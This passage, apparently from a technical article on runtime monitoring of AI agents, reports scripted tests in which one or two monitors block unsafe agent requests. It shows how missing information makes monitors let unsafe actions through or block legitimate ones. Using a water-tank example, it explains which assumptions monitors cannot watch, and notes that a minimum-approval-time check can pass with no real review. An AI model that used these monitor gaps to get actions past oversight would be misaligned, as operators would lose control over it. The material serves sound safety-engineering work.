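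In a test with 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests, all 6 unsafe requests went through when there were no monitors. With either monitor alone, 2 went through, and with both, none did. No safe request was blocked in any set-up. In a second test, each report needed approval for the incident it described. When the monitor had no data on which incident an approval was for, it let 1 of 6 unsafe reports through. When it had no data on approvals at all, it blocked both legitimate reports. Missing information can therefore cause a monitor to allow unsafe actions or block legitimate ones, as the condition on observations predicts.

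These were scripted cases with known answers, so they don't show how often the system would fail in real use. In separate speed tests, a guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.6 with one and 1.2 with eight, but these monitors did almost no work of their own.

### Assumptions that a monitor can't watch

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers can verify some properties beforehand that they can't monitor directly during operation. The same is true of some assumptions, as the tank's contract shows.

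| Assumption | What a monitor can watch |
|---|---|
| The tank starts between 3 and 6 | The first level reading |
| The pump adds 2 units | A flow meter on the pump |
| The controller can operate only the pump's switch | Its permissions and a log of its commands |
| Users draw 0 to 2 units per step | A flow meter on the outlet |
| At most 3 units of other water come in | The level, compared with both flow meters |
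| Nobody else depends on the well | Nothing at the waterworks |

Assumptions about timing, permissions and recorded effects are the easiest to monitor because the evidence appears where the operator already has equipment or software. For an agent, these assumptions cover how long a service takes to reply, which files the agent may open and how much it has spent.

Operators find it much harder to monitor how people use an output after it leaves their control. If the waterworks publishes its drawings for a new pump, a factory may use the pump for a liquid that corrodes it, and no sensor at the waterworks will detect this. Even inside an organisation, a log can record that a manager approved an order within two seconds, but not whether the manager read it. An operator can replace the assumption "a person reviews every order" with "every approval takes at least a minute", which a monitor can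 check, but a manager can wait a minute without reading the order.

A monitor can measure a delayed effect and still fail to prevent it. A gauge in the neighbouring farm's well would show the water level falling. But if groundwater takes months to respond to the pump, the level will keep falling for months after the waterworks switches the pump off.
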